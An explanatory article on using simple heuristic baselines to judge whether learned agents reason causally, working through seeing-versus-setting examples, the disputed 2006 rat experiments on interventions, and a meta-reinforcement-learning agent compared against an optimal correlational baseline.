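# Heuristic baselines as a test of whether a learned agent reasons causally

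## What a comparison with simple rules can show

A heuristic baseline is a simple fixed rule that researchers run on the same task as a learned agent to compare their scores. The agent is a computer program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), by imitating recorded play, or by predicting large amounts of text, as language models are. In research on causal reasoning, the task depends on what will happen if somebody changes something. A baseline might choose at random, choose whatever usually goes along with a good result, or repeat the action that worked last time. None of these rules represents what causes what, so if one of them scores as well as the agent, the score alone is a poor reason to credit the agent with causal reasoning.

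By 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan had set out the rule that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to machine learning. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with an anecdote that one of them heard in the early 1990s. Some rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in colour, although rats barely see colour. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do it. The rats had used a shortcut, which is a rule that succeeds on a test for some reason other than the ability the testers want to measure. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to look for surprisingly strong baselines before they credit a system with a more sophisticated ability.

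Recent agents still pick up shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), reinforcement learning taught an agent to answer factual questions with web search, and its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% in 30 training steps. Meanwhile, the agent came to associate an irrelevant cue with searching, and the association carried over to maths questions. It formed no such association for a second tool, Python, which it never learned to use effectively. Because the agent picked up the shortcut while it was learning to search well, a rising score doesn't rule out shortcuts.

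A raw score also has no natural zero, so finding out what an agent scores by doing nothing requires running that baseline on each set of tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customers' requests. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, had passed 35%. The empty agent did well because some requests are impossible by design (changing a non-refundable ticket, for instance) and the scoring counts doing nothing as a success. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes only 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks.

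### Seeing a value and setting it

One small game is enough to explain the causal vocabulary. Four quantities, A, B, C and D, take fresh values on every trial. A varies at random around 0. B is A plus some random noise, and the noise follows the same bell curve as A, so the two have equal variance (the usual measure of spread). C and D depend on them exactly:

B = A + noise  
C = −2A  
D = −0.5B

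A causal graph is a diagram of such a system, with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects, and no loops. The arrows in this graph are A → B, A → C and B → D. A is a confounder, a common cause of B and C that makes them correlate although neither affects the other.

Now the experimenter sets B to −5. A player has to pick the variable that will come out highest, and earns that variable's value.

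One player treats the −5 as something it has merely observed. This is conditioning: taking note that a variable has a value and updating beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. Half of B's variance comes from A, so on average half of any unusual value of B comes from A too:

E[A | B = −5] = (Var(A) / Var(B)) × (−5) = ½ × (−5) = −2.5

Here E means the average, and the bar means "given that". If A is −2.5, then C is 5. D should be 2.5. The player picks C.

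That would be the right choice if B had drifted to −5 by itself, but the experimenter set it there. Setting a variable from outside is an intervention, written do(B = −5), and it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines this operation as replacing the variable's equation with the fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Here, B = −5 replaces B = A + noise. A still averages 0, so C does too, and D is −0.5 × −5 = 2.5. A causal player picks D and earns 2.5, while the player that conditioned earns 0 on average.

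| Variable | Average when B happens to be −5 | Average under do(B = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | 0 |
| B | −5 | −5 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that point into a variable, and gives the randomised drug trial as a real case. In such a trial, a coin flip, rather than a patient's education or health insurance, determines who takes the drug. In Galles and Pearl's example, someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but they can infer nothing about the season if they have just switched it on themselves.

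### Trials on which the players disagree

Without the arrow from A to B, B is only its own noise. It has no causes in the graph, so setting its value removes no arrows. Seeing B at −5 and setting it to −5 lead to the same predictions, with A and C averaging 0 and D at 2.5, so both players pick D.

A discriminating trial is one on which the causal strategy and the baseline choose different actions. The game is a discriminating trial only when the arrow is in place. Without the arrow, both choose the same action, so repeating the game can't show which of them a player is using.

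This matters because tests usually mix the two sorts of trial and report an average. Suppose that 80% of trials lack the arrow. The causal player earns 2.5 on every trial. The correlational player, which conditions, earns 2.5 on those 80% and 0 on the rest, for an average of 2.0. The gap between them is 2.5 on trials with the arrow but only 0.5 on average. This dilution makes a real difference harder to detect. If scores on single trials vary as much as before, a gap one fifth the size takes about twenty-five times as many trials to detect. Dilution also makes a bad result look respectable, since a player that gets every causally interesting trial wrong still earns 80% of the maximum.

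The remedy is to report separately the trials on which causal reasoning and a simple rule give different answers. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues did this for a five-variable game of the same design in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). They split the trials by whether the variable that the experimenter sets has a cause in the graph.

### Reference players from floor to ceiling

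A score is easier to interpret against several baselines than against one. The lowest baseline is normally random choice, which in the four-variable game earns an average of (−5 + 0 + 0 + 2.5) / 4, or about −0.63. Next are simple heuristic rules, such as avoiding B, which will clearly be −5, and guessing among the others. That rule earns 0.83 on average. In Dasgupta and colleagues' game the corresponding figures are −1.25 and about 0, so an agent there can score well above random choice by learning one trivial fact.

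| Player | Arrow A → B present | Arrow absent | Mix with 20% present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Guess, but avoid B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlational player | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Oracle | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Dasgupta and colleagues' Optimal Associative Baseline performs as well as possible using only correlations. It uses the exact statistical relationships among all the variables but has no information about which ones cause which. It is much harder to beat than a rough rule of thumb, because an agent cannot beat it just by having better statistics.

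Either an oracle or an ideal observer can serve as the ceiling. An oracle is a hand-built player that gets the true causal structure from the researchers. An ideal observer has to infer the structure, so it updates its beliefs exactly on the evidence so far and acts on them. The difference matters whenever the agent also has to discover the structure for itself. Suppose that B drives one of C and D, that A drives the other, and that nobody has yet run an experiment to find out which is which. The ideal observer can only guess and averages 1.25, while the oracle earns 2.5. An agent that averages 1.25 here has made no mistake, but it would look half competent if compared with the oracle alone. An oracle that passes every task also proves that the tasks can be passed, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using one for this purpose.

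### Three ways of comparing

The most common comparison is by score. It is easy to run and shows how much the agent earns, but many different strategies can earn the same amount. *CausalGame* (2026), a test for language-model agents, acknowledges that its survival rate cannot reveal how an agent reasons about causal structure. It adds a 16-point rubric, with 11 points for causal reasoning, which another language model applies to each session. The rubric comes closer to measuring causal reasoning, but it rewards explicit causal chains and well-cited evidence, and an agent can write a good explanation of choices that it made on some other basis.

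Researchers can instead look at the choices themselves. Action agreement is the share of trials on which the agent chooses the same action as a given strategy. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured it for an optimal strategy and four simpler rules in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, and noted that the rules work because they so often match the optimal strategy. If a rule matches the optimal strategy on 850 of 1,000 trials, only the other 150 can distinguish the two. An agent might choose correctly on all 850, then follow the optimal strategy on 75 of the remaining trials and the rule on the other 75. Its agreement with the optimal strategy would be high, at 92.5%, but its agreement with the rule would also be 92.5%.

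High agreement figures therefore need careful interpretation. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that language models matched a recency rule, which chooses based on the latest outcome, on 78–91% of decisions on average. Some of that agreement may reflect overlap between the recency rule and other sensible strategies. The finding is persuasive because people showed a much weaker recency bias on the same tasks, and overlap alone would not explain that difference. The same method can also compare agents with ideal players. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) gave both identical inputs, compared their outputs, and found them virtually indistinguishable on prediction and gambling tasks.

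The remaining approach is to find which strategy makes the agent's choices most probable. Real agents make mistakes, so each strategy needs an allowance for error. Suppose both players in the four-variable game make their preferred choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise choose equally among the other three variables. On a discriminating trial, a choice of D has probability 0.9 under the causal strategy and 0.033 under the correlational one, a ratio of 27 to 1. A choice of C favours the correlational strategy by the same ratio. If an agent picks D eight times and C twice in ten such trials, the evidence favours the causal strategy by 27 to the sixth power, or nearly 400 million to 1. On a trial without the arrow, the ratio is 1 whatever the agent does, so these trials don't affect the result.

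Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out how psychologists do this with people. They add up the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each choice in light of everything that came before it:

log-likelihood = Σ log p(choice on trial t | earlier trials, model)

A model with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits the data better, so researchers subtract a penalty for each parameter or test the model on choices not used to fit it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used the second method, and its fitted model predicted those choices better than a baseline of each agent's own choice frequencies in all 38 comparisons.

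Model comparison ranks only the models included in it, which is why Wilson and Collins insist that the rivals must not be strawmen. It can also select the wrong model. When they generated noisy artificial data from the most complex of five models and then fitted all five, the model that had generated the data was selected only 30% of the time. The winning model can also behave very differently from the agent. In an example they take from earlier work, the data came from a simulated learner whose good option turned bad partway through. A rule that just repeats past choices fitted better than "stay after a win, switch after a loss", because the learner's choices came in long runs. But when run on the task, the repeating rule ignores reward and never switches. Wilson and Collins advise running the winning model on the task to see whether it behaves like the agent.

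### What follows from beating or matching a rule

If an agent reliably beats a rule, we can conclude only that it is doing something other than following that rule. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this limit with a language task in which a model judges whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A common baseline sees only the second sentence. Feng and colleagues made three copies of every pair, one for each possible answer, and replaced the first sentence with the answer itself. The baseline cannot do better than chance on this test, since it sees the same sentence with three different answers, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% by copying the answer from the first. The test is worthless, but the baseline's failure makes it look hard. Real data has milder cases.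 When the researchers also gave the baseline the last noun of the first sentence, it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

Beating the best possible member of a class of rules is much stronger evidence than beating just any member, because it excludes the whole class. If no player that relies on correlations can average more than 2.0, an agent that averages 2.3 over enough trials is not relying on correlations, and there is no need to test such rules one by one. This argument holds only if the rule really is the best in the class being excluded. On discriminating trials in the four-variable game, the correlational player has perfect statistics but misuses them and earns 0, while the rule that guesses while avoiding B earns 0.83. Beating the correlational player on those trials therefore shows only that an agent does not treat a set value as an observed one. A researcher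 who wants to conclude more has to check the cruder rules as well.

Matching a rule's score proves the least, so a strong baseline is a reason to examine the agent's choices. If the causal player's attention lapses on one trial in five and it picks A or C, its average falls to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, exactly what the correlational player earns in the diluted mix. But when the arrow is there, the causal player still picks D four times out of five, and the correlational player never does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same point with the kind of sentence pairs that Feng and colleagues used. A high-scoring baseline shows that a model might be ignoring half of its input, but when the experimenters edited that half, they found that the models made good use of it in many cases.

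### Three claims that need separate evidence

An agent can use evidence from interventions, represent a causal graph, or act optimally without doing the other two, but papers on causal agents often conflate the three.

Optimal action needs neither of the other two if the structure never changes. An agent that has earned a reward of 2.5 for picking D a thousand times will pick D again. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, notes that an agent can learn to exploit a causal relation in this way, or by imitation, with no notion of an intervention. Careful tests therefore use held-out structure, meaning a causal graph, or a link in one, that never occurred in training. Lansdell's own test prevents trial and error in a different way. An agent watches an object bounce between three buttons, one of which opens a door, and then has too few steps to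 try the buttons in turn. Trained agents usually went to the right button, but an agent with no causal model could do the same by following a simple rule to head for whichever button the object was touching when the door opened.

A player can also use evidence from interventions without a graph. Suppose a player once set B to 5 and recorded that D fell to −2.5 while A and C stayed around their usual averages. When asked about B = −5, the player flips the signs in its record and picks D. This interventional rule reuses the recorded results of interventions without building a graph, and it is optimal in this game.

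To distinguish causal reasoning from a simple rule, the experimenter has to ask about something the record does not cover. Suppose the record shows that D averages −1.5 when only A is set, to 3, and 2.5 when only B is set, to −5. A affects D only through B. If both are set to these values at once, a rule that adds the recorded effects predicts 1.0 for D. The graph gives 2.5, because setting B breaks the arrow from A to B, so A can no longer affect D. An agent that answers 2.5 has done better than the adding rule, though a more elaborate rule for combining records could still give the same answer. An agent could also have the right graph but make an arithmetic mistake, and a test that counts only rewards would score it as having no causal knowledge.

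## Rats that seemed to tell seeing from doing

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues tested rats on the difference between seen and set values, more than a decade before Dasgupta and colleagues tested a learning program on it. They concluded that rats can predict the results of interventions after only watching events, and that no associative theory of the time could explain how. Associative theories explain behaviour by learned links between events that occur together, so they served as the correlational baseline. Researchers have proposed other simple explanations since 2009, and the dispute is unresolved.

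### The light, the tone and the lever

Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, describe six days of training. Each day, every rat had four trials on which a tone followed a ten-second light, four on which sugar water followed the light, and four on which a second sound and sugar water came together. The tone and the food never occurred on the same trial. A rat that took earlier events for causes, and put the pairings together, would arrive at this graph:

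tone ← light → food ← second sound

For the test, the experimenters gave each rat a lever it had never seen before. Whenever one rat pressed its lever, the tone played for ten seconds in its chamber and in a partner's chamber next door. The partner's lever did nothing, so both rats heard the same tones but only the first rat caused them. The experimenters gave no food, and counted how often each rat poked its nose into the food trough during the tone as a measure of how strongly it expected food.

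A causal reasoner that hears the tone without having pressed the lever can infer that the light has probably occurred, and that food is therefore likely. If it has just pressed the lever, the press is an intervention that cuts the arrow from light to tone, so the tone is no longer evidence of food. The second sound's arrow runs towards the food, and making the sound leaves that arrow in place. A causal reasoner should therefore search for food less after a tone it made than after one it didn't, but search just as much after the second sound whether or not it made it. A rat that has learned only associations (tone with light, light with food) should search equally in all cases.

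The rats behaved like the causal reasoner. The experimenters started with 32 animals and analysed 23, after excluding five that searched too little at the end of training and losing four to equipment failure. Rats searched less during self-made tones than their partners did (P < 0.05, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one). With the second sound, the two groups did not differ reliably. When no sound was playing, all four conditions averaged between 279 and 305 pokes, so the rats that triggered their own sounds had not simply lost interest in the trough. But the causal conclusion depends on the contrast between the two sounds, which had a P value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

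Another difference was that the rats had heard the second sound together with food, while only the light connected the tone to food, and this weaker link might have been easier to disrupt. A second experiment, with 40 rats, therefore compared the common-cause training with a chain, tone → light → food, in which the light was again the only connection between the tone and food. In the chain, a tone the rats produced themselves should still bring the light and then the food. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) report in *Rational Rats* that pressing the lever reduced searching after common-cause training but not after chain training.

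The supplement complicates this result. During the tone, rats searched less if they had made the tone themselves (P < 0.01), and this reduction did not differ reliably between the two kinds of training. The difference appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone had ended. That window makes sense for chain-trained rats, because food would be due then, but after common-cause training food would be due during the tone. Chain-trained rats also searched less in the later window even when the tone simply sounded, so there was less searching for a lever press to reduce.

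Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, raise a further problem with the causal prediction itself. The tone is evidence of food only if the rat does not know whether the light has occurred. In the first experiment, the rat could see that the light was off. An ideal observer using the graph above would then expect no extra food after either kind of tone, and would search equally in both conditions. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the bulb because a pilot study had shown that chain-trained rats did not respond reliably otherwise. This leaves more room for uncertainty about the light. Bowers and Timberlake also suggest avoiding the problem with a different graph, in which some unseen event causes the light, the tone and the food.

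### A lever in the way

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a more mundane explanation, response competition. A rat that has just made a tone is at the lever, and if it keeps handling the lever, it has less time to poke into the trough. Its partner may be anywhere in the chamber, with nothing to keep it from the food. This explanation doesn't require the rats to use a causal graph, or even to differ in what they expect.

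Blaisdell and colleagues anticipated this objection in their supplement. They note that rats searched a lot after making the second sound, so a rat can evidently press and then search. Rats who made the tone also pressed about as often as their partners, 21 times on average against 19. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, reply that the original data do not show, for all conditions, which presses occurred during the sounds. Two rats can press equally often over half an hour even if only one is busy with the lever while the tone is on.

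Dwyer and colleagues repeated the procedure and recorded those presses. Rats searched less in conditions where they pressed the lever more during the sound, as competition between the two behaviors predicts. The experiment did not reproduce the contrast between the two sounds. According to Blaisdell and Waldmann, the reduction in searching was small and unreliable for the tone but reliable for the second sound, the reverse of the 2006 pattern. They say they cannot explain the discrepancy.

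They do argue that the competition account fails to explain either data set. If pressing crowds out searching, rats that press more should search less, yet neither laboratory's data showed a reliable negative correlation within conditions. Dwyer and Burgess answer that such correlations can mislead because some rats are more active than others. An active rat may both press and search a lot, which would hide any competition between the two. That is a fair point, but it makes the competition account harder to refute, since only a comparison between whole conditions then counts against it.

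Blaisdell and Waldmann rely on further experiments that Leising, Wong, Waldmann and Blaisdell published in 2008. In two of these, some rats heard an unfamiliar click just before the tone, when another rat was pressing the lever. The click did not reduce searching, but pressing the lever did. In another experiment, rats produced the tone on one day and only heard it on the other. They searched less only on the day they produced it, regardless of which day came first. A pooled analysis found the reduction on the first tone a rat produced, before it could have learned much about the lever.

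These results are hard to explain if rats slowly learn a link between lever and tone. Response competition predicts all of them, because a click does not keep a rat at the lever, yesterday's presses do not interfere with what the rat does today, and the first press interferes as much as the tenth. Distinguishing response competition from causal reasoning requires trials on which a rat makes a sound that still leads to food. Leising and colleagues included such trials and again found no reduction when rats made the second sound. In a related paper, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) also question the comparison with the click, because it assumes that a rat will take an unfamiliar event for the cause of whatever follows it. If the rat does not, it would keep searching even if it reasoned causally.

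### A conditioning model that made a prediction

Response competition does not obviously explain why the two sounds should differ. Kutlu and Schmajuk (2012) offered an explanation for the difference in *Classical conditioning mechanisms can differentiate between seeing and doing in rats*. They simulated the experiments with a conditioning model based on work published by Schmajuk, Lam and Gray in 1996. The model tracks learned links between events and the animal's attention to each event, but has no causal graph.

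Their explanation depends on the fact that food never arrives during the test. An event that comes before the absence of food can become inhibitory, meaning it lowers the animal's expectation of food. When a rat produces the sound by pressing a lever, both the press and the sound can become inhibitory. After common-cause training, the rat pays little attention to the tone, so the press strongly inhibits the response to it. The rat searches less when it has pressed the lever, and searching recovers when the tone plays by itself. After the other kinds of training, the rat pays close attention to the sound. The sound then becomes inhibitory and the press becomes only weakly so (conditioning researchers call this overshadowing), and the rat searches about as much whether or not it has pressed.

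So the model produces both halves of the 2006 pattern. It also implied, though nobody had reported this, that pressing should reduce searching equally after every kind of training when there are only a few test trials. The early part of the original group's data should therefore look like the results of Dwyer and colleagues. Kutlu and Schmajuk obtained the data for the second 2006 experiment and for the 2008 experiment with the two test days, and found the predicted pattern in both. Causal model theory, the original group's account, does not explain this pattern, because a reasoner that knows the causal graph should treat the two sounds differently from the start.

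### What rats do just before they press

All these experiments counted pokes in ten-second blocks that began with the sound. Bowers and Timberlake repeated the common-cause test with 20 rats and recorded each rat's behavior every tenth of a second, including the seconds before the tone. They found the familiar reduction during tones the rats produced themselves (P = 0.003). But just before the tone, the rats about to press searched the trough more than their partners did (also P = 0.003).

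Neither a lower expectation of food nor competition from the lever predicts that earlier peak. Competition is also hard to reconcile with the fact that rats that had just pressed spent at least as much time at the far side of the chamber as their partners did. If pressing did not stop them getting there, it can hardly have kept them from a trough about five centimetres from the lever. Bowers and Timberlake propose instead that hungry rats treat a small protruding lever rather like prey. In their account, the rats search, seize the lever and then search again, so a tone that starts with the press comes when they have just stopped searching.

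They could check this on the partner rats, whose levers did nothing. These rats also searched more than usual just before touching the lever and less than usual around the touch, although no tone followed. The earlier experiments had lacked this baseline. The drop in searching was briefer than in the rats whose levers produced tones, so it may not account for the whole effect.

Bowers and Timberlake also fitted curves to the searching of the rats that made tones, and their own account fitted far better than the alternatives. This is less convincing than the check on the partners, because their curve had five adjustable numbers for 15 points, while the curve based on lower expectation had one. Even with a penalty for the extra numbers, a curve that flexible has a good chance of following a hump and a dip. The peak before the press is better evidence, because theories of feeding sequences from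 1998 to 2001 already implied it. But the experiment had no chain group and no second sound, so it cannot explain the contrast on which the original argument depends.

### When a baseline comes after the result

Everyone who proposed a simpler explanation knew what it had to reproduce. A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that a sound draws 20 pokes when it merely occurs, and that pressing the lever blocks a share *k* of them:

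pokes after a press = 20 × (1 − k)

If the self-made tone draws 10 pokes, *k* is 0.5. A second sound that also draws 20 pokes should then draw only 10 when the rat makes it. If it still draws 20, the account fails. A defender can rescue the account by giving each sound its own *k*, 0.5 for the tone and 0 for the other sound. But the formula would then fit any pair of reductions, so the fit is no evidence for the account.

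The accounts can be compared by what they imply about pressing the lever before anyone adjusts them to a particular result:

| Account | Self-made tone, common-cause training | Self-made sound that leads to food |
|---|---|---|
| Associations alone | No change | No change |
| Causal reasoning | Fewer searches | No change |
| Response competition | Fewer searches | Fewer searches |
| Conditioning model, few test trials | Fewer searches | Fewer searches |
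| Conditioning model, more test trials | Fewer searches | No change |

The conditioning model is the best supported of the simple accounts. Its basic structure is older than the rat experiments, and it predicted which of two patterns should appear at which stage in data that Kutlu and Schmajuk had not yet seen, so those data could have proved it wrong. Without such a test, a model that can produce both patterns might be too flexible to be a useful baseline. Dwyer and Burgess acknowledge that the model combines so many mechanisms that only extensive simulation can show what it predicts, and they ask whether many simple processes are really simpler than a few complex ones. The reduction on the first self-made tone also remains difficult for any theory to explain if the press has to acquire its effect during the test.

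The causal account is also adjustable. Bowers and Timberlake point out that causal model theory does not specify which graph a given course of training will produce, so with a suitable choice of graphs it fits the results of both laboratories. They also object that the original group found no reliable difference with the second sound and treated this as proof that there was none, although a sample of 23 rats is too small to prove that.

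Later experiments have not strengthened the causal case. *Associative analyses of reasoning-like behaviour in rats* (Burgess, 2012) reports three more from Cardiff, where Dwyer and Honey worked, and none confirmed the causal predictions. *Neural Investigations into Causal Interventions and Reasoning in Rats* (Wong, 2013), from Blaisdell's own laboratory, tested the prediction that only rats whose lever pressing was goal-directed rather than habitual would show the effect. Neither of the two main experiments supported it. The evidence leaves open whether rats can reason about causes, but the 2006 result no longer gives much reason to think they did so in that experiment.

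### Hand-coded rules for simulated animals

Researchers who study simulated animals can write a baseline as a program and run it on the same tests as the learner. The Animal-AI environment, a virtual arena with tests adapted from animal experiments, includes agents that act at random, follow hand-coded rules or learn. One level of its tests is meant to require causal reasoning.

Running a rule as code captures physical complications that a verbal description can miss. "Search wherever you expect food" doesn't mention that a rat at a lever has to leave it to search. A hand-coded agent has to get past the same obstacles in the same arena as the learner, so its score reflects them. Researchers can also finalize the code before testing the learner. If they rewrite the rule after seeing the learner's results, they can fit it to those results, as the rats' interpreters could, and the revised rule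 needs new tests that it could fail.

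## A meta-trained agent against the best correlational player

Even a rule that researchers write down in advance can be weak, and a critic can object that a cleverer rule of the same sort would have done better. Dasgupta and colleagues ruled out this objection for correlational rules. For every test problem, they calculated the best choice according to the exact correlations, and they compared their trained agent with a player that always makes that choice. The agent beat this player when the agent could only observe. In a second experiment, the agent could also intervene. A rule with no causal graph could have earned nearly the maximum in that experiment, but Dasgupta and colleagues did not score it.

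### A new graph in every game

The agent is a small recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. It plays very short games, each with a different causal graph. During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the strengths of the network's connections over many games. The researchers freeze those connections before the test, so the agent can hold what it learns about a new graph only in its internal state. This method is called meta-reinforcement learning because slow learning across games produces a procedure for learning quickly within one.

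Each graph has five variables in a fixed order, and an earlier variable can affect any later one. Each of the ten possible links has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. A variable equals the weighted sum of its causes plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent never sees one of the variables, which has no causes and can confound the others.

Each game has five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picks one of the four visible variables, the game sets it to +5, and the agent sees the values of the others. In the last step, the game sets a visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and earns its value.

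The researchers drew 12 graphs at random and kept them out of training, along with every graph that differs from one of them only in its labels. This gave them 408 graphs for testing. Each has four possible final settings, so there were 1,632 test games.

Two ordinary reinforcement learners without memory did no better than the simplest rules. One learned a single value for each action and earned −1.247, about the same as random choice. The other could see which variable the game had set and earned 0.080, about the same as a rule that only avoids that variable. To score well above 0, a player has to use what it saw earlier in the same game.

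### What the best correlational player knows

The Optimal Associative Baseline receives the true joint distribution of the variables, which gives the exact probability of every combination of values. The agent, by contrast, sees four samples. When the game sets variable i to −5, the baseline picks the variable j with the highest value of

E[Xⱼ | Xᵢ = −5]

which is the average to expect if Xᵢ had merely turned out to be −5.

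One of the possible graphs shows where this goes wrong. H is the hidden variable, and every noise term has the same variance:

A = H + noise  
B = A + noise  
C = −A + noise  
D = A − B + noise

Suppose the game sets B to −5. A has two units of variance and B has three, so the baseline estimates A as two thirds of B, or −3.33. It then predicts 3.33 for C and −3.33 + 5 = 1.67 for D, so it picks C. But setting B has no effect on A, so C earns 0 on average and D, which a causal player would pick, earns 5.

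An agent that beats this baseline also beats every player that chooses based on what usually accompanies a value of −5, however many samples that player has.

It doesn't count against every use of correlational data, though. Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that the joint distribution determines the whole causal graph if the relationships are linear, the noise terms are normally distributed with equal variance, and no variable is hidden. The game meets the first two conditions. In Dasgupta and colleagues' notation, the baseline's joint distribution covers all five variables, including the one hidden from the agent, so it determines the graph. The baseline loses because it uses this distribution only for conditioning.

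### Beating it by observation alone

In the first experiment, the agent's choices determined what it saw but changed nothing in the graph. If it picked B, it saw a case in which B happened to be 5 and the other variables had values consistent with that. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a workshop paper from the same year by Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, compares this to studying people who already smoke a lot.

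The agent earned more than the Optimal Associative Baseline (P = 6 × 10⁻⁵). The researchers split the games by whether the variable set in the last step had a cause in the graph. The agent led only in games where it had one, and those include all the discriminating trials. This split is more informative than the small P value, because an agent that was just better at coping with noise would not be expected to do better in only one group.

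The workshop paper divides the games with a cause once more. The agent had a significant lead only where the cause was unconfounded. Two small graphs show what a hidden variable does to an observer:

| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| X | H + noise | H + noise |
| Y | −H + noise | H − X + noise |
| Average Y under do(X = −5) | 0 | 5 |

In the second graph, H cancels out of Y, leaving X's noise with its sign reversed plus Y's own noise. X and Y therefore have the same variances and the same negative correlation in both graphs, so observing X and Y cannot distinguish the graphs, however large the sample. It is reassuring that the agent's lead disappeared where observation often cannot provide the answer.

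The agent also did slightly better than a version that received random observations instead of choosing its own (P = 0.003). Agents that saw only ordinary samples, with no variable at an extreme value, did worse, but they improved with more samples.

This experiment still lacks a baseline that uses the size of a variable's response to guess what causes what. Suppose the only link is A → B, with weight 1. B averages 5 when A happens to be 5, but A averages only 2.5 when B happens to be 5, because half of B's value is typically its own noise. A small response therefore suggests that the link runs the other way or that the two variables share a cause. A player could disregard any response well short of 5 and otherwise follow the correlations. In the graph with A, B, C and D, it would disregard all three responses to B, guess among A, C and D, and earn 1.67 on average, while the Optimal Associative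 Baseline earns 0.

This rule would have to be run to know how it would do over all 1,632 games. It often fails when links reinforce or cancel each other. But it would agree with the correlational player whenever the set variable has no cause, because full responses in those games are always multiples of 5. Any lead it had would therefore come from games where the set variable has a cause, the same split as the agent's. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that the agent distinguished seeing from setting, but it is less clear whether the agent did so with anything like a causal graph.

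### When the agent can intervene

In the second experiment, picking a variable actually set it to +5. The overall gain over the observing agent was marginal (P = 0.06). The gain was much clearer in games where the variable set in the last step shared a hidden cause with another variable (P = 10⁻⁵). One intervention is enough to tell the two small graphs apart, because when X is set to 5, Y averages 0 in the first and −5 in the second.

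The workshop paper reports that the agent scored close to the upper bound, set by an oracle, with and without confounding. The two papers differ somewhat on the unconfounded games. The original summary says that interventions helped only with confounding, while the workshop paper says that the observing agent scored lower even without it. This seems odd, since observation should in theory be enough in those games.

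Dasgupta and colleagues explain in the workshop paper that if the agent has already set the same variable during the first four steps, the final values are just the negatives of the ones it saw then, apart from noise. This makes the prediction "relatively easy", they write, whereas the observing agent has to combine several observations. They had chosen −5 for the last step so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising results at +5, but in a linear graph it can still use those results by reversing their signs.

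### A table with the signs flipped

Neither paper scores a rule based on this regularity, so the rough estimate below of how one would do is inferred from the design of the game.

In a linear graph, setting variable i to a value x gives

E[Xⱼ | do(Xᵢ = x)] = x × Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the total effect of i on j. To find it, multiply the link weights along each route of arrows from i to j, then add up the routes. T doesn't depend on x, so changing x from 5 to −5 changes only the sign of the average.

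A player can therefore set each visible variable once and write down the results. In the last step, it finds the row for the variable that the game has set, reverses the signs and picks the highest value. For the graph with A, B, C and D, its table looks like this, with the noise left out:

| Variable set to +5 | A | B | C | D | Choice when the game sets it to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | C, earning 5 |
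| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 | D, earning 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Any other, earning 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Any other, earning 0 |

These are the oracle's choices, and noise rarely changes them. Total effects are whole numbers, so unequal averages differ by at least 5, while the noise in a single reading has a standard deviation below 0.5 even in the most densely linked graphs. If two variables tie, the player does equally well on average by picking either one. The table's reward should therefore almost exactly match the oracle's.

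It does this without representing any arrows. In the first row D is 0, although A affects D both directly and through B, because the two effects cancel. The entry would also be 0 if A had no effect on D. This is an interventional rule in the strict sense, and it is closely related to the "change" rule that Lampinen and colleagues did score against a later agent.

The main results of the second experiment are what a player with this table would produce. A hidden confounder doesn't mislead it, because an intervention has already cut the confounder's arrow by the time the player records the result. New graphs are no obstacle either, since it fills in a new table in each game. Even the finding that the agent did better by choosing its own interventions than by receiving random ones fits. Four well-chosen steps fill all four rows. With random choices, the chance that the row needed at the end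 is still empty is

(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32

and the player then has to guess.

The second experiment shows that the agent learned to collect and use the results of interventions, which is an achievement for a network that could do neither before training. But it gives little reason to think that the agent inferred a causal graph.

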